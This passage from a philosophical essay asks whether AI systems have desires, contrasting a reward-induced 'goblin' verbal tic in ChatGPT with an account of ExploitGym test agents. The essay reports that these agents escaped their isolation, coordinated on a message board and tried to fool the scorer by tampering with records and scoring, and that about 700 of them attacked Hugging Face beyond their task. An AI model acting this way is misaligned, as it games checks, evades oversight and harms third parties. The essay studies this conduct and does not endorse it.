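One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a person could choose among only a thousand remarks at each of thirty turns, there would be 10<sup>90</sup> sequences to prepare for, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *True Believers* argues for a similar reason that the brain must have some compact way to represent the world. So if a real system talks sensibly for an hour, we can be confident that it isn't using a table. This is a good defence of the intentional stance as a way of finding out what something wants. It doesn't help anyone who says that predictable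 behaviour is all there is to wanting, because Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but thinks that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. He compares the machine to a suitor who repeats romantic lines that a friend whispers to him. We don't credit the suitor with the poetry. This seems right, but we discover that he is repeating lines by learning where his words come from, not by listening to them more carefully. To that extent, the comparison supports Block, since it suggests that we need to know how a reply came about before we can say whose desire it expresses.

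Block allows that something could think without working as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that *some* ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent.

### Useful fictions and states in the head

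Some critics take Dennett to be saying that desires are useful fictions. He prompted this reading by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a point we use to calculate how the object will balance or fall, but nobody could find it by cutting the object open. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that such points are only convenient simplifications, and Fred Dretske that they are real.

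Dennett replies that only some invented points are worthless. One is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, from which nobody will learn anything. A centre of gravity is worth taking seriously because it helps us describe real forces, and a desire is too if it helps us describe a real pattern in what someone does.

He illustrates this with Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street by calculating the movements of particles. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But if they don't realize that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that desires exist only in the observer's interpretation, because the pattern is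 there whether or not we choose to look for it.

The intentional stance doesn't satisfy philosophers who think that a desire must be a particular state inside the agent, a view called representationalism. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, held that having an attitude towards something means being related in the right way to a sentence in an inner "language of thought". On Fodor's view, the rival chess program had no opinion about getting its queen out early, because no part of it expressed that opinion.

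The opposing view is interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether it applies to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system doesn't need a separate part, such as a particular neuron, for each of them.

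Dennett's best argument against Fodor is that we have far more attitudes than we could have spelled out to ourselves. You have believed for years that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, but the thought had probably never occurred to you until now. He also imagines two robots whose programs work differently but would make them act the same way in all circumstances. He thinks the robots have the same beliefs and desires, whatever sentences they contain. Block's machine makes this second argument less convincing, because it is another case of different workings producing the same behaviour.

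Dennett expects that scientists will find some version of a language of thought in the brain, because human language is the only model we have of a system that can represent so much so compactly. But he thinks this would be a discovery about how people manage to have beliefs and desires, not part of what it is to have them.

The two views differ most over cases like Davidson's poisoner, who wanted to spare Charles pain and also wanted him out of the way. A representationalist can say that one of these desires was a state that caused the poisoning and that the other played no part. An interpretationist has to look for a difference in the wider pattern of the man's behavior, such as whether he would have poisoned Charles if Charles had not been in pain. If there were no such difference, Dennett would probably say there was no fact about which desire moved him. This conclusion is easier to accept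 about the sentinel who loves the ritual and also does his duty than about a man who says he killed out of mercy.

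## A chatbot's goblins and the goals of AI systems

Unlike Dennett's chess program, which couldn't say whether it liked having its queen out, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can talk at length about likes and dislikes. This doesn't make it much easier to find out what ChatGPT wants, if it wants anything. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins in metaphors much more often than before. For example, it might call a small fault in someone's program a "little goblin".

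ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text, often trillions of words, and then on examples of good answers and people's rankings of its own answers (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In the later training, they may use a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely in future. OpenAI traced the goblins to one of these signals.

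### How the goblins spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began when users complained that a new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen them a few times. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody was very worried, because both words had been rare to begin with.

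A few months later, staff and users noticed many more creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. This time, the "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for ChatGPT offered a clue. It produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Choosing it added instructions telling the model to be a playful and wise mentor, be enthusiastic about science, and undercut pretension through playful language. The parts of the instructions that OpenAI quotes don't mention any creatures.

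If 10,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins, the 250 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 0.8 per response. The other 9,750 would contain the remaining 100, or about 0.01 per response. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had given to the same task during training, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. It did so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, although nobody at OpenAI had intended it.

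This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but not the ones elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. So the company tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower starting point without the instructions.

OpenAI concluded that the tendency had spread from one setting to the other, and that a feedback loop could strengthen it. Playful answers score well, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples in further training, which makes goblins even more likely to appear. The examples used to train the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and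 pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, goblins and gremlins appeared in its responses even more often than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage mentions of them, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

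### A liking, a part or a habit

We might explain the goblins by saying that the model likes them, that it was playing a character who would mention them, or that training left it with a verbal habit. OpenAI's report calls the goblins both a "strange habit" and a "strange affinity".

The second explanation fits only some of the evidence. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from a nerdy personality that accounted for very few responses, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired that personality. A role could explain this, as it explained the tomb guard's 21 steps. But the guard stops counting his steps when he leaves the mat, whereas goblins also became more common in answers where nobody had asked the model to be nerdy. They became more common again in GPT-5.5, which didn't have the nerdy personality.

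The model might still be playing the nerdy mentor without being asked to. We could test this by looking at the rest of the answer. If the model were playing the part, we would expect enthusiasm for science and jokes about pretension to have spread along with the goblins. If a goblin appears in an otherwise dry answer about income tax, the model has kept one of the character's phrases but not the rest of the character, which is much the same as having a verbal habit. OpenAI's figures are about particular words, so they don't rule out some unprompted acting, but the Nerdy instructions can't be the whole explanation.

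When a user asks what lives in her pond and ChatGPT mentions frogs, her question explains why the word is there. The goblins are unusual because they can appear in answers to questions that have nothing to do with them, such as a question about tax.

A desire for a high score is another possible explanation, but it fits poorly with the goblins in answers given without the Nerdy instructions. The Nerdy reward was available only when those instructions were present, so these goblins earned nothing from it. If the model had been trying to earn that reward, and could tell when it was available, it should have mentioned goblins only in the Nerdy answers. Instead it was more like the patients who kept responding to a warning after the experimenters had disconnected the electrodes.

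Likings have causes, just as habits do, so OpenAI's discovery of the reward doesn't prove that the goblins are only a habit. If parents laugh whenever their daughter mentions a goblin, their laughter may lead her either to say "goblin" without thinking or to love goblins. Similarly, the reward explains how the models came to mention goblins so often, but we need other evidence to decide whether training gave them a liking or a habit.

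### What would show a liking for goblins

If ChatGPT liked goblins, we would expect it to bring them up in more than one way. It might suggest a goblin as the villain of a user's story, recommend a book of folklore, or offer to name a file after one. If we told it not to write "goblin", it might describe a small green creature that lives in a cave. That description would be weak evidence by itself, because a model that has learned to write about mischievous creatures may produce a near-synonym when it can't use one word.

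A better test would depend on what the model believed. Suppose we told it that a filter would delete the word "goblin" from its answers before anyone read them. If it wanted people to read about goblins, it would have some reason to misspell the word or use another. If it had only a habit, it would probably go on writing "goblin". We could also give it a tool it had never used, explain that the tool adds a picture of a goblin to an answer, and see whether it used the tool when nobody had asked for a picture.

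We could then test whether the chatbot would give anything up for goblins, for instance by letting it choose between two versions of a task, one of which leaves room for goblins but makes it harder to answer the user's question well. A consistent preference for the goblin version, across different tasks and wordings, would be fairly good evidence of a liking for goblins. So would a tendency to return to them after an interruption.

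These tests assume that a verbal habit wouldn't make the model look for new ways to mention goblins. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we need some assumption of this kind, and this one seems reasonable. If the model used unfamiliar tools, got round filters and accepted worse results in order to mention goblins, its behaviour wouldn't really be a habit.

The simplest test would be to ask ChatGPT why it mentions goblins, but we couldn't rely much on its answer. It has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain their tastes, so it could describe a love of goblins whether or not it had one. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that models' descriptions of their own behavior are often misleading.

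OpenAI's report describes a word that became more frequent in many settings, and a training process that would make it more frequent. It doesn't describe the model searching for goblins by varied means or giving anything up for them. So a verbal habit is the best of the three explanations. On this account, the model has even less of a purpose than Radio Man, who will cross a room to reach a radio.

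### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A goal is much easier to find in what some of OpenAI's other systems did in July 2026. The company was testing agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. According to the ExploitGym paper, about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete in the specified way.

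OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' "chains of thought", the text in which a model works out what to do next.

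METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the workings of the scorer, the program that would mark their attempts. It reached this conclusion after considering the motive we might expect, that they were looking for the answers.

The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to make an illegitimate success look legitimate. METR's understanding is that OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and that the agents could have got full marks by just submitting their flags.

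The same belief explains why the agents called any agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned", and why they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. A mere habit of breaking into computers wouldn't lead an agent to avoid seeing the correct answer.

METR also used AI agents to examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The examining agents recorded every reason for joining that seemed to appear in each agent's reasoning, so one agent could have several.

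| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents showed interest in the scorer, but most were also interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30 per cent.

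We should treat these figures as rough. METR didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully, and says it was often hard to tell the two motives apart. An agent might want the record of another attempt to copy the solution, or to see what the scorer had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. The fact that the agents already had their flags is stronger evidence than the percentages, since it doesn't depend on how anyone classified their reasoning.

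### Changing plans and counting the cost

The agents also did the kinds of things we would look for in a chatbot that liked goblins. Before attacking Hugging Face, they had tried several ways of getting an illegitimate flag past the scorer. Some worked on replacing the software they had to attack with an easier version, some on altering the records of what they had done, and others on interfering with the scoring itself. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. One agent, which had been assigning work to many others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected with the test. When the others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

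The agents also weighed what they might lose. One planned an experiment that would have helped the others learn more about the scorer, but might have made its own task fail. It put the risk at more than 10 per cent, decided there was too little to gain, and abandoned the plan. Another agreed to end its run early for an experiment, reasoning that its own chances of success might already be close to zero. We can understand both decisions because we can see what each agent stood to gain or lose.

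Saying that the agents "wanted to understand the scorer" probably oversimplifies the motives of some of them. METR says that the agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, and joined in the broad hope of finding something interesting. Many recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

The agents' oddest apparent desire was to help one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain it. METR's investigation didn't cover this. If the researcher is right, a tendency that developers encouraged in one setting appeared in another, as the goblins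 did. But the agents helped each other in ways that depended on what they thought the others needed, sometimes to their own disadvantage, so we have better reason to say that they wanted to help than that ChatGPT likes goblins.

### Goals that come from a prompt

Some philosophers would still hesitate to say that the agents wanted anything. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

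They discuss agents that write software, which divide a large job into smaller ones, test their work and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

- The user's prompt sets the agent's goal.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent has no lasting memory in which beliefs could build up.
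- The original training, the later training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all shape what the agent does, and none of them is clearly in charge. What looks like a goal may be a patchwork of separate tendencies.

The first complication doesn't seem very serious. A sentinel's orders come from somebody else, but he can still want to follow them. The ExploitGym agents also wanted something their prompt hadn't asked for. It told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. If an agent wanted only to follow these instructions and realised its task was impossible, it could have said so and stopped.

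The agents partly overcame the second complication by leaving messages for one another. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and much more time left. The effort to fool the scorer therefore outlasted the agents that began it. This makes it harder to decide whose goal it was, but that each agent started with no memories is a poor reason to deny that there was a goal.

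Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question may greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies.

One view is that each session produces a different agent. If we ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. This view fits the ExploitGym agents well, since each had its own task and could compare its prospects with the others'. But it makes a liking for goblins harder to establish. The rise in goblins appears across millions of conversations, and if each conversation has its own agent, we would have to find evidence of a liking within a single conversation.

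The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs. When a model contradicts itself from one session to the next, it may be saying things it doesn't believe. ChatGPT may mention goblins because it expects people to enjoy them. We could test this by telling it that we find them tiresome and seeing whether it stops. But almost any answer might please somebody, so this explanation is useful only if we say in advance which answers would count against it.

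The goblins also show that stable behaviour isn't enough for a desire. They turned up with different users, on different subjects and in several successive models, yet they are poor evidence that any of those models wanted something. The ExploitGym agents did many different things in a few days, and we can make sense of much of it by supposing they wanted to pass. Keeping the same goal while changing the means seems to matter more than repeating the same words.

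Goldstein and Levinstein suggest investigating this with games. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. One version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played the role of the player who could refuse. Researchers could vary the prompts to see whether strategies like this persist.

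### Looking at behaviour first

We might hope to settle the matter by looking inside the models. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings, but not to a human brain's. They think this access will eventually make the question easier for representationalists like Fodor than for interpretationists like Dennett.

Friedman and Duede are doubtful. Researchers usually look for an internal state with the features that philosophers associate with belief or desire, but different mental states can share many of those features. Their example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may plan her case on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing that he is. The assumption guides what she says in court just as a belief would. To find out whether she believes it, we have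 to see whether she also relies on it outside court, for example when he offers to look after her house.

The same problem would arise with goblins. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that always occurred just before ChatGPT wrote "goblin", and suppose suppressing it stopped the model from writing the word. They would have found part of what produces the word, but we would expect such a pattern whether the model liked goblins, was playing a role or was writing the word out of habit.

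Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with what a model does in a wide range of situations. They mention four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the user's prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. OpenAI learned a good deal from varying the first when it compared answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. The tests for a liking would mostly vary the prompt and the tools.

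But OpenAI got its most useful evidence from the scores that the model had received in training, rather than from its behaviour in different situations or its internal activity. We rarely have such a detailed record of how a person came to do something. OpenAI learned from the record what to change, though we can't tell from it whether the result was a liking or a habit.

Friedman and Duede also think that scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. OpenAI, for example, could remove the reward behind the goblins without deciding what the model felt about them. But one question on Friedman and Duede's list is harder to answer this way: what we owe to language models, if anything. Goldstein and Levinstein note that one important account of harm depends on whether someone's desires are satisfied.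 If ChatGPT really liked goblins, an instruction not to mention them might matter to it, and we couldn't find out whether it did by measuring only how well the instruction worked.

### Whether we attribute too much

The critics' simpler objection is that it is a category error to say that a language model believes or wants something. Millière and Buckner describe this as a common sceptical view, on which people make the error because they treat the model as if it were human. A milder sceptic might allow us to pretend that models have beliefs and desires, because this helps conversation go smoothly, as long as we don't take the pretence literally.

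At the opposite extreme, Cappelen and Dever start from the way we ordinarily talk. We say that ChatGPT answered our question, and they think we are usually justified in saying so. Answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, so they conclude that we are justified in attributing those to ChatGPT too.

The critics are right that people attribute mental states to language models too easily. When one of the ExploitGym agents discovered the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. If a person wrote this, we would take it as good evidence of excitement, but a model that has learned from human writing might produce the same words without being excited. The critics need a different argument to deny that the agents wanted to pass, because our evidence for this desire includes how they changed their plans and what they risked, as well as their tone.

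Some sceptics argue that language models can't have goals because they only predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". Later training rewards the models for other things, and the task a system learned on doesn't fully describe what the system does. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but we also do other things. Millière and Buckner also point out that language models are not like Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, because the models produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount of that data.

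A sceptic who regards the agents' desires as a useful pretence can accept everything METR says about their motives, and would make the same predictions as someone who thinks the desires are real. Dennett would say that the success of such predictions is evidence of a real pattern. The sceptic can agree that the pattern is real and still deny that the agents wanted anything, perhaps because she thinks a desire must involve feeling. The same disagreement arose over Radio Man, and further study of the agents' plans will not settle it.

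Cappelen and Dever's argument doesn't help us much with odd desires, even if it is sound. Suppose ChatGPT really does answer a question about tax, and so intends to answer it. We still don't know whether it mentioned a goblin because it wanted to or out of habit. We can't tell from the way people talk, because they say "it loves goblins" as readily as they say "it answered my question".

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to understand the scorer so that they could pass, and they could say so. If we had asked one of them what was good about passing a test that it knew to be impossible, it might have said only that this was its task. Gosling's man on holiday couldn't say much about what was good about breakfast either, but we could still explain why he was looking for a restaurant.
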